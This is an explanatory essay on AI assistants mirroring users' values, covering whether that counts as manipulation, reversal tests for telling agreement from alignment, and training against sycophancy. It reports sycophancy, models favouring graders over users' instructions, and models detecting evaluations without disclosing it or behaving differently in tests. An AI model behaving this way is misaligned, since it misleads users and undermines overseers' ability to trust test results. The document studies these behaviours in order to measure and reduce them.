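Some users want agreement and know they are getting it. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. In their example, someone asks a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics. A person who asks a chatbot for encouragement before an exam is in a similar position. They don't take its enthusiasm as evidence, so the first premise is false in their case.

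But people can assent only to what they understand. The Reddit user who abandoned a project after learning that ChatGPT's praise was sycophantic had enjoyed the praise but also taken it as an assessment. Many people know that chatbots flatter their users but don't know that a particular answer would have been different for someone else.

Klenk doubts that awareness makes an influence harmless. In one example, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. If this is manipulation, as Klenk thinks, then the third premise isn't needed. A user could know that an assistant was mirroring them and still come to trust it because of the mirroring.

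### Does adapting to users respect them?

People reasonably disagree about how to weigh duty against independence. If an assistant gave everyone the same answer, it would press one set of values on millions of people. Starting from each user's values leaves the choice to the user, much as a good architect works to each client's priorities. Advice that fits the user could therefore be evidence of good service, contrary to the second premise.

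This defence works for an assistant that applies the user's values, but not for one that seems to hold them. Take the woman who writes about duty and asks whether to turn down a job abroad to care for her father. The assistant could say that if duty matters most to her, she would probably regret leaving. That applies her own priorities without implying that the assistant shares them. If it says instead that few people regret honouring such an obligation, she may think she has found independent support for her view, when this answer was also adapted to her.

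Adapting to the user is also harder to defend when a question concerns facts or other people. The user's values don't determine whether a drug is safe, and when a user describes a quarrel with a sister, the sister also has a stake in the answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, describing sycophancy as a failure to keep a boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity. Roughly, this means that a system's social adaptation to people also affects its judgment of what is true.

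The philosopher Sarah Buss raises a different doubt about the appeal to autonomy, arguing that manipulation doesn't take away people's autonomy because they still make their own choices. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in response, false information can prevent people from achieving the ends they have chosen. If the woman wanted a second opinion and got back her own, she still made the decision herself, but without the check she wanted.

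### Can an assistant manipulate people if no one intended it?

Developers don't usually set out to build an assistant that pretends to share users' values, and the assistant may have no intentions at all. The term sycophancy comes from research on people, where it refers to strategic flattery and deference. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that sycophancy in AI works in a fundamentally different way.

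Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires, even between humans. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend this.

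Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention. The algorithm could come to use methods that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Noggle lists several possible responses. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, that machines can't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. One could also adopt Klenk's account, or blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent the result.

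The objection about intent is much weaker on Klenk's account, but whether mirroring counts as manipulation then depends on why the assistant mirrors people. Much of the tendency to agree seems to arise before preference training. Mirroring left over from that stage wasn't selected for its effect on users, so it would be accidental on Klenk's account. But if a developer compares two versions of an assistant and keeps the one that mirrors more because users rate it higher, the mirroring is no longer accidental, because its function is to win approval.

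Two assistants could therefore give a user the same answer, and only one would be manipulating the user. This is awkward if the main concern is protecting users, since both answers affect the user in the same way. Carroll and colleagues note that a definition centred on effects on people would give less weight to incentives.

The indifference account may also cover too much. Klenk says it is still a challenge to avoid classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. Preference training selects every kind of answer, including clear explanations and good arguments, partly because raters liked it. One way to narrow the account is to ask what raters were responding to. Giving reasons is part of the explanation for the assistant's behaviour if raters preferred an answer because it gave them good reasons, but not if they preferred it because it repeated their opinion.

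### Innocent mirroring between people

People often adapt to one another without doing anything wrong. They pick up a friend's vocabulary, dress up for an interview and keep quiet about politics at dinner. Shlomo Cohen counts many such influences as manipulation but argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because it eases awkwardness and helps people cooperate. Buss makes a similar point about romance, which often involves behaviour one could fairly call manipulative. If mirroring is acceptable between people, it is hard to see why it should be objectionable in an assistant.

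The answer depends partly on what people expect of each other. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A dinner guest who nods along to the host's opinions doesn't violate those terms, but a financial adviser who nods along to win a prospective client's account does. People use AI assistants for both company and advice, sometimes in the same conversation, so the same reply may be harmless at one point and misleading at another.

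Someone who tells two friends on opposite sides of a dispute that each is right risks being found out when the friends talk, but an AI assistant's users rarely see each other's conversations. People who mirror others also usually have convictions of their own, which limit how far they will go. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues more generally that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other.

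Even if mirroring is manipulative, it may not be wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that it is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it. Misdirecting an opponent in a game isn't wrong at all, while saving lives may justify manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Agreeing with someone's account of a quarrel to calm them in a crisis might be justified in this second way.

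The argument that value mirroring is manipulation is strongest when people consult the assistant for advice, the assistant presents their values as its own independent judgment, and its developer selected it because users approved of it. The argument is weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

### Six cases

The accounts agree about some cases and disagree about others. The table applies them to the person whose values are being mirrored:

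| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster joins a congregation to sell a fake investment | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not on this basis | Manipulative |
| A candidate tells each audience what it already believes | Manipulative if audiences don't find out | Manipulative | Not on this basis | Manipulative |
| A therapist repeats a client's words back to them | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if the aim is to help the client think |
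| An assistant drafts a speech in the user's voice | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| An assistant mirrors users only because of its training | Manipulative only if intent isn't required | Manipulative only if a false belief is enough | Not on this basis | Manipulative if approval explains the mirroring |
| A company tells an assistant to build rapport before a sale | Manipulative unless users know | Manipulative if the rapport is feigned | Not on this basis | Manipulative |

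The first case is a common crime known as affinity fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in *Avoiding Investment Fraud in Your Faith-Based Community* that people may be especially quick to trust someone who appears to share their beliefs and values. Financial Advisor's *SEC Issues Investor Alert on Affinity Scams* reports 2012 charges that a self-described "social capitalist" took $11 million from investors in church congregations. Cases in the SEC's *Affinity Fraud* include a $20 million fraud in which two relatives allegedly used talk of their faith to target church members.

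According to the SEC's definition of affinity fraud, some fraudsters really do belong to the group they target. A fraudster who targets a congregation may sincerely share its faith, in which case the congregation is deceived about the investment but not about the faith. Shared faith is weak evidence that an investment is sound, but the fraudster uses it because it persuades people. Fraudsters also often recruit respected leaders, many of whom believe in the scheme and lose money themselves. A pastor in this position isn't trying to trick anyone, yet the fraud succeeds because the congregation trusts the pastor. An AI assistant could play a similar part if a company used the trust the assistant had gained to sell a bad product.

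The candidate resembles the politician in one of Gorin's examples, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters use their reason to infer from the quotations that he shares their values, and he needs them to do so. In a second example, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts popular policies on everything else to win. Gorin supposes that these policies are also the right ones and that the candidate argues for them well. Persuaded voters have good reasons for their choice, so it is not faulty on most trickery accounts. Gorin still thinks that the candidate manipulates them, and Klenk agrees because the candidate chose the arguments only for their effect.

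The therapist and the assistant drafting a speech both use someone else's words without claiming to share that person's values. A therapist who says "you felt you had let him down" gives the client a chance to hear the thought and correct it. The same words would count as manipulation under the indifference account if the therapist said them only to keep the client paying for sessions. The user who asked for a speech knows whose values it expresses. The speech could still manipulate its audience, depending on what the speaker believes and why they chose those arguments.

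An assistant that mirrors users only because of its training shows some of Carroll and colleagues' marks of manipulation, but not clearly all of them. It may have an incentive, and the influence is usually covert. Harm is possible, since Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Intent is harder to establish, because a reversal test can show that an assistant's answers follow the user's opinion, but not that it plans to gain trust by doing so.

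When a company tells an assistant to build rapport before a sale, the intent comes from the company. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. If the assistant disclosed that it works for a retailer, the objective would be revealed and this definition might no longer apply, but the customer could still be unaware that the assistant was pretending to share their values to gain their trust. The case also resembles Gorin's patient liar, because sound early advice can make bad advice more convincing later. A customer who buys a suitable product comes to no harm, but Klenk's account still classes the mirroring as manipulative because the company would have used it to sell an unsuitable product too.

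### Moral reframing

A speaker can use a listener's moral language without claiming to share their values. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews research on using a listener's own moral values to argue for a position they would normally oppose. In the United States, liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. A liberal who wants conservatives to support same-sex marriage might therefore stress that gay Americans are patriotic, rather than that they deserve equal rights.

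In several experiments, arguments were more persuasive when they appealed to values people already held. Conservatives became more concerned about the environment after reading that pollution is dirty and contaminating than after reading about the harm it does. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument for it was that the armed forces help reduce inequality. In a field experiment, canvassers asked people on their doorsteps about their moral values, then argued for abortion rights, and the argument persuaded people when it used a value the person had named. An assistant that learned a user's values from conversation could tailor its arguments in the same way.

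Feinberg and Willer cite several studies in which reframing had inconsistent results, and suggest that some of the messages may not have connected the issue closely enough to the audience's values. Reframing also made no detectable difference to people who already supported the position. If the same is true of chatbots, an assistant that repeats a user's moral language while agreeing with them won't strengthen their opinion much, but it could still affect their trust in it.

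Reframing could persuade people in two ways. It may give them a reason they hadn't considered, for example that pollution violates a purity they already care about. Or it may suggest that the speaker belongs to their group. In one study that Feinberg and Willer describe, environmental messages persuaded conservatives largely because the conservatives thought the values in them came from a conservative source. This second way relies on similarity instead of a reason, and it misleads listeners if the speaker only seems to share their values.

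Existing experiments make it hard to tell how well reframing works without apparent similarity. Feinberg and Willer cite a study in which conservatives gave more support to a left-wing presidential candidate who spoke of patriotism and tradition. But Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, point out that participants had also read that these were the candidate's own principles. Participants may have responded to the candidate's apparent sincerity as well as the framing of the policies.

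Some people feel uneasy about using reframed arguments. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between a message based on liberal values and one based on conservative values to win conservatives over to environmental policies. Most (73 percent) chose the conservative message, mainly because they thought it would be more effective. Those who rejected it tended to want to stay true to their own values, and one called it "too disingenuous". Even those who chose it felt slightly less sincere and comfortable about using it (3.09 on a five-point scale) than they expected to feel about using the liberal message (3.27).

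The political theorist Keith Dowding would support those who refused. Under his conditions for persuasion in a democracy, speakers may not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. This rule seems too strict for someone who openly explains how an issue looks from another person's standpoint, as a teacher might. It is also hard to apply to an assistant, because it isn't clear which reasons, if any, an assistant accepts. Klenk instead considers whether the speaker chose the framing to help the listener see a reason or only because it would work.

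An assistant can argue from a user's values without implying that it shares them if it says whose values it is using. If someone who cares about loyalty asks about national service, it could say, "If loyalty matters most to you, this is the best case for it," and add that people who put liberty first often reach a different conclusion. Researchers could compare this answer with one that appeals to loyalty without saying whose value it is. If the explicit version persuaded fewer people, the difference would suggest how much of the other version's effect came from apparent similarity.

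## Can agreement be told apart from alignment?

When an assistant takes someone's side in their own moral language, it's natural for them to conclude that it is guided by what they value. But all they have seen is surface agreement, a match between its answer and their belief. Their conclusion is about alignment, which means that a system is reliably guided by the values or interests it is meant to serve, including when no one is watching or approving. The two can come apart in at least three ways:

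- Stated values need not govern actions. An assistant might tell a user that privacy matters a great deal, then book them a clinic appointment and paste their whole medical history into a form that asked only for a name.
- A match with the user's opinions need not serve the user's interests. Someone who wants above all to stay healthy may believe that a supplement can replace their heart medication. If the assistant agrees, it supports the opinion and endangers their health.
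- Serving one user need not respect other people. A man who manages his mother's savings may want to lend himself some of the money. An assistant could help him do exactly what he wants, at his mother's expense.

The last case shows that to call a system aligned, we need to say whose values or interests it is meant to serve. The assistant may be aligned with the son but not with a bank that offers it to customers on the condition that it protects account holders.

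### Why most conversations can't settle the question

Suppose an aligned assistant works out the best-supported answer to each question, while a mirroring assistant repeats whatever the user thinks. A user asks both of them 20 questions and already holds the right view on 18. Both assistants give the same answers to those 18, so those answers don't help tell them apart. They differ only on the other two, where the aligned assistant disagrees with the user and the mirroring one agrees.

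Only those two answers distinguish the assistants, and the user is likely to misread them. A user who believes they were right every time will give the mirroring assistant 20 out of 20 and the aligned one 18. In the earlier example of an adviser with unknown values, one disagreement also revealed more about mirroring than five agreements did, but a user can learn from a disagreement only if they recognise it as evidence and not as a mistake.

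Developers have the same difficulty in training. If raters judge answers by their own opinions, both assistants earn the same reward when the raters are right, and the mirroring one earns more when they are wrong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related finding from the company's work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

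### A month with a chatbot

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examined how people judge AI after about a month of chatting rather than a few questions. Twenty participants chatted with a bot called Day, sending it an average of 159 messages each. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to talk as if to a good friend and no mention of values. In a two-hour interview afterward, participants judged how well AI could extract their values from these chats, embody those values by answering as they would, and explain its conclusions.

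To check accuracy, the researchers had participants complete a questionnaire on 19 values, rating from 1 to 6 how much each of 57 descriptions was like them. A model answered the same items on their behalf using only their chats. Its rating matched the participant's 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time.

For comparison, two people choosing ratings at random, with all six equally likely, would match exactly 17 percent of the time and come within a point 44 percent of the time. Real answers cluster around certain ratings, so chance agreement can be higher. On valuing freedom of thought, the model came within a point 75 percent of the time, but it scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance. On that measure, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model could have reached 75 percent by giving nearly everyone a similar rating. On humility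 it came within a point less often (59 percent), but its corrected score was 0.48, so it was better at telling participants apart.

Participants also rated answers that the AI had written in four characters, without knowing which was which. On personal questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them, the character based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for similarity to them, while a character designed to hold opposite values averaged 2.27. The AI could write as a participant or as that participant's opposite, depending on its instructions, so sounding like someone is no evidence that it is guided by their values.

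At the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, though some may already have thought so beforehand. Only seven agreed that AI can have them. In a blind comparison, 15 preferred a chart based on their own questionnaire answers to the one inferred from their chats.

The AI's explanations influenced some participants even when the evidence was thin. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 in importance. The model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up, and after reading this explanation he began to think the model was right. Another participant was less impressed when the model used his lunch of a "cheap but good kebab" as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. Yun and colleagues therefore treat their interviews as evidence of perceived rather than actual alignment.

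The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of a person to steer them or draw information out of them. An assistant that knows someone dreads disappointing people could use that knowledge equally well to support them or to sell them something. Participants could read the AI's reasoning but couldn't tell from it whether an explanation served their interests. The study's own chatbot had no hidden objective, so the researchers are warning about a possibility they did not observe. The participants were also young, averaging 23, and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks.

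### A worked reversal test

Agreement alone can't show whether an AI is aligned, so a tester has to create a conflict. On value questions, which may have no agreed right answer, a reversal test does this by presenting opposing opinions from two users.

Suppose two users are both 45-year-old teachers from the same town, and their messages are identical except for one sentence. One writes, "I think voting is a duty, like jury service." The other writes, "I think the state has no business making people vote." Both then ask whether voting should be compulsory. The table gives invented answers from three assistants, with each position scored from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour):

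| Assistant | To the user who sees voting as a duty | To the user who opposes compulsion | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes. It's the least we owe each other." | "No. Staying at home is a right." | 9 and 1 |
| B | "On balance, no. Fines would raise turnout, but a duty means more when people choose it." | "On balance, no. Fines would raise turnout, but at too high a cost in freedom." | 3 and 3 |
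| C | "People disagree. Supporters say it gives the poor an equal voice." | "People disagree. Critics say it punishes people for staying silent." | 5 and 5 |

The shift, s(t, u) − s(t, u′), is the position given to the supporter minus the position given to the opponent. It is 8 for assistant A and 0 for assistants B and C. Assistant B speaks to each user's values but gives both the same verdict, and tells each something they might prefer not to hear. Assistant C also scores 0, but it gives each user only their own side's arguments. To detect this, the tester would have to record which arguments each answer includes as well as its position.

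The tester should also ask the question with no opinion attached. If assistant A then scores 3, it moved six points toward the supporter and only two toward the opponent. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should repeat each version. A shift of 8 between users means little if answers to the same user already range from 1 to 9.

A system can pass this test without being aligned. An assistant that always defends its owner's politics would show no shift, and neither would one that recommends the same bad investment to everyone. The test also gives the wrong result when the user's values should affect the answer. Two people deciding whether to move abroad may deserve different advice because one cares more about family and the other about work.

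### Other ways to create a conflict

ELEPHANT's two-sided scores come from presenting a dispute both from the user's side and from the side of the person whose interests oppose theirs. This method can expose an assistant that applies one standard to the user and another to everyone else, but it can't expose a consistent prejudice. An assistant that always sided with parents against teenagers would pass, because it would clear exactly one party in each of their quarrels. Forcing a verdict also prevents the assistant from giving a good answer, which is that it has heard only one account and can't yet say who was at fault.

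Hiding the user's identity is simpler. The tester removes the memory profile, the stated opinion and any personal details, then sees whether the answer changes. But Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a model may still infer who is asking. A change in the answer may also be appropriate. Advice about painkillers should change if the user has kidney disease, so someone still has to decide which details are relevant.

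Watching what a system does can test whether its stated values affect its behavior. For example, an assistant that has told a thrifty user how much it dislikes waste could be given a budget and asked to buy a printer. If it buys an expensive model when a cheap one would do, its stated dislike of waste did not determine what it bought. Buying the cheap one would not prove that it dislikes waste, because it may only have inferred what this user would approve of. A better test would have the assistant make a purchase that the user will never review.

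Safety researchers use more elaborate tests of this kind. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents decide to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. They compared the agents' decisions in tests with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Even a system's recorded choices can therefore misrepresent how it behaves elsewhere, though here they made the models look less safe than they were.

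Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for the cause of an answer directly, as Yang and colleagues did with sycophancy. In principle, this could distinguish an assistant that agrees because the user is right from one that agrees because the user said so. But researchers need examples of both kinds of agreement to know what to look for, and they identify those examples by the model's behavior. If a reversal test mislabels some agreement as sincere, a detector built on its results will repeat the mistake. Users of a commercial assistant can't examine it this way.

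No single method is enough, and developers already combine several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, along with the limits of each.

### Moral competence and moral performance

An assistant might give both users in a reversal test the same sound answer without understanding why it is sound. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Haas and colleagues start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it.

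Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring competence:

- The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.
- Moral multidimensionality means that a good decision depends on many moral and non-moral considerations, which vary with the context.
- Moral pluralism means that a system used around the world will meet people with different moral outlooks.

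Value mirroring makes the facsimile problem worse because the user supplies the moral language the model needs to imitate. Pluralism makes mirroring hard to recognise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A model that does this might be explaining a disagreement fairly or giving each user the perspective they already hold.

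The *Nature* paper calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For mirroring, an adversarial test could change an irrelevant detail, such as the user's party, and check that the verdict stays the same. A confirmatory test could change something that should matter, such as whether the mother agreed to the loan from her savings, and check that the verdict changes. An assistant that always gives the same verdict would pass the adversarial test and fail the confirmatory one.

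Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) try to measure the parts of moral competence separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, they score how well models identify morally relevant features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice when they need more information. An assistant would get credit for the last of these if it said that it had heard only one side of a quarrel. They also object that most tests use ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features, whereas a real user may not mention the most important one.

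Researchers disagree about how much moral competence current models have. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) claims in its full title that AI agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and it proposes testing for structural conditions of competence before anyone decides which values a system should have. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It found that when leading models wrote marking guides for the moral analysis of a case, their guides covered 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in guides written by people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could identify what matters morally in 1,000 stories and in altered versions of them, and also reached an optimistic conclusion.

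These results show that models can identify moral considerations when asked, but not that they will raise them with a user who would prefer not to hear them. A model asked to analyse the case of the man and his mother's savings may well list the mother's interests. Testing whether it still mentions them when the son himself asks for help with the transfer would reveal more. If it doesn't, it has the competence but fails to use it. Competence could even make mirroring more effective, because a model that can identify every consideration has more to choose from when producing an answer that pleases the user.

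The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the *Nature* paper's authors works, quotes the paper as saying that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale. This is plausible because no tester can try every situation. But if an assistant may be mirroring its users, testers also need evidence about when it uses that competence.

### When a model suspects a test

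All the behavioural tests assume that a system behaves much the same outside them. Models increasingly recognise tests, which weakens this assumption. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. More broadly, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

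Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

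Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's real objective and telling it a false one moved them substantially in opposite directions. This suggests that a sycophancy test is least reliable when the model can guess that it measures sycophancy. An assistant might keep its position when a scripted user announces their politics and then demands an opinion, yet defer to a real person whose views emerge over an hour of conversation.

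The purpose of a reversal test is harder for a model to recognize when the two users appear in separate conversations, because the contrast between them is what reveals it. Testers could make the purpose harder still to recognize by starting from real conversations, with the user's permission, and changing only the sentence that reveals an opinion. That would not help if a model behaved well whenever it detected signs of any kind of test.

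### When matching the user is what alignment means

A good reply to this suspicion is that, on personal matters, an assistant should serve the user's own values. If someone asks how to spend their savings or whether to change careers, alignment requires matching those values, and an assistant that applied an independent standard would serve the user badly.

The reply holds for values but not for opinions. Someone who puts financial security first may long to leave a steady job for a friend's start-up. An assistant guided by their values would tell them that the move looks risky, while one that mirrors their opinion would tell them to go. A tester can therefore find the conflict they need even in a purely personal decision, because what people feel like doing can go against what they care about.

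A reversal test for personal advice would vary the two separately. The facts about the job stay the same for four invented users:

| What the user puts first | What the user is inclined to do | Advice guided by the user's values | Advice that mirrors the user's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Leave | Stay | Leave |
| Security | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Adventure | Leave | Leave | Leave |
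| Adventure | Stay | Leave | Stay |

The two kinds of advice are identical in the second and third rows, where the user is already inclined to do what their values favour. A real adviser would also ask about rent, children and the friend's accounts, and an inclination may reflect something the user values but hasn't mentioned. Still, an assistant whose advice changed with the user's inclination but never with their values would be sycophantic even by this reply's standard.

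An assistant can also match a person's values only as well as it knows them. The model in Yun and colleagues' study inferred from one man's silence about national security that he didn't care about it. The researchers also worry that a profile built during a bad month, such as one of exams or social anxiety, could present a passing state as a lasting trait. An assistant that relied on such a profile would keep matching it after the person had changed. For a large decision, the assistant could say which values it is assuming and ask the person whether it has them right.

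The reply is weakest when other people bear the consequences, as the mother does when her son borrows her savings. Many decisions that people call personal, such as whether to leave a marriage or move a parent into a care home, also affect other people, and the user's values don't determine how much those people's interests count.

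## What could reduce misplaced trust?

A remedy for misplaced trust should bring people's trust closer to an assistant's trustworthiness, and simply lowering trust may not do that. Suppose an assistant answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones follows 90 percent of each, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones, for 74 good decisions. If a warning makes the user suspicious of every answer, they might follow only 60 percent of each. They would then accept 48 right answers and reject 8 wrong ones, for 56 good decisions.

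Suppose instead that the user learns something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and follows 75 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. That makes 87 good decisions (the numbers are invented). Trust fell in both cases, but only the second user is better off. Value questions have no answer key, so the aim there is for users to know whether an assistant's agreement is independent of their own opinion.

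Developers can also make the assistant more trustworthy without trying to change how much users trust it. A more trustworthy assistant doesn't always earn more trust. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first persona kept more of its correct answers under pressure than the default assistant, yet people trusted it less.

### Training models to resist pressure

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes two methods from 2024 that reduced sycophancy in models. Wei and colleagues trained models on artificial examples in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Papadatos and Freedman built a detector for sycophancy inside a reward model and used its signal to choose among several possible answers.

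In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding agreement for its own sake, and being factually correct. On SycophancyEval, this reduced sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points when the prompt suggested an answer. The training had included no prompts of that kind, so the improvement generalized beyond the training examples.

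A model that never changes its answers would do well on many sycophancy tests, but it would be a bad adviser. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models for this problem. When a model answered a question correctly, a simulated user objected without giving evidence, and the researchers recorded whether the model abandoned its answer. When it answered wrongly, they showed it a note containing evidence for the right answer and recorded whether it switched to that answer.

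They then used preference training to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. A second version, joint training, also taught them to accept good evidence. The table shows the changes for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Training | Gave in to a baseless objection | Corrected a mistake after a reference note | Corrected a mistake when the user made the same point |
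|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Checking factual claims | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On obscure facts, the simpler training improved everything. On factual claims, it made the model more stubborn in general. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often users are right. Suppose that every objection is either baseless and aimed at a correct answer, or backed by evidence and aimed at a wrong one. If q is the share of the second kind, the training helps overall only when

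32.9 × (1 − q) > 53.7 × q

which means that q must be below about 0.38. If more than 38 percent of objections are sound, this model would end up with fewer right answers than before.

Joint training avoided the loss here, but not in every test. It failed to improve both abilities on one of the four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, two for a smaller Llama model, one for Google's Gemma and three for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen gave in to pressure least often before training, but training it to resist made it give in more often on all four sets.

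Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models drive both giving in and accepting evidence, which helps explain why training against one can damage the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this link depends partly on how much room a model has to reason. When a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When it has enough room, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Cutting an assistant's replies short to save money could therefore make the trade-off worse.

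The right stage for a remedy seems to depend on the type of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the data that models first learn from, because much of the tendency to side with a user's stated opinion is already there before preference training. But in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent after text prediction and present in every version that had gone through later training, across 13 versions of models from five families. Cleaning the initial training data would therefore do little to stop this second type.

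These methods mostly target questions with right answers. On a question such as whether voting should be compulsory, a trainer can reward a model for taking the same position with users who hold opposing views, but that doesn't settle which position the model should take, or whether it should take one.

### Telling an assistant not to flatter

Giving a model instructions takes fewer resources than training it, and users can often add their own. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two example instructions. The gentler one tells the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The firmer one tells it to treat claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

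In Naveed and Fain's experiment, instructions to put accuracy first made the model much better at keeping correct answers under pressure, but only slightly less likely to absolve both parties in a quarrel. Such instructions may therefore help more with factual questions than with moral judgments, where the model has no correct answer to maintain.

An assistant told to find flaws may raise needless objections to a sound plan, leaving its user no better able to tell real objections from routine ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery helped people accept critical information, which suggests that developers shouldn't expect it to soften such criticism.

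### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their models should do

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

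OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) contains the rule most relevant to mirroring. Tone and style may adapt to hints about the user, but truthfulness and objectivity may change only if someone explicitly asks. OpenAI reasons that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. Under this rule, a memory profile showing that a user is conservative could make an answer about abortion less formal, but it shouldn't change the assistant's position. Users can still ask for a one-sided case, and will then know why they got it.

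OpenAI also promises never to deliberately use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, and not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. But it describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet, and acknowledges that training can teach them to behave otherwise. The Spec covers only the model, so product features such as memory lie partly outside it.

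The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the spec's two latest versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Mirroring produces many difficult cases, because respecting a user's values and flattering the user can lead to almost the same reply.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and not to flatter people or encourage reliance that doesn't serve them. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions. Both companies reject flattery, but neither document can show how a model actually treats two users who disagree.

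### Tests of political even-handedness

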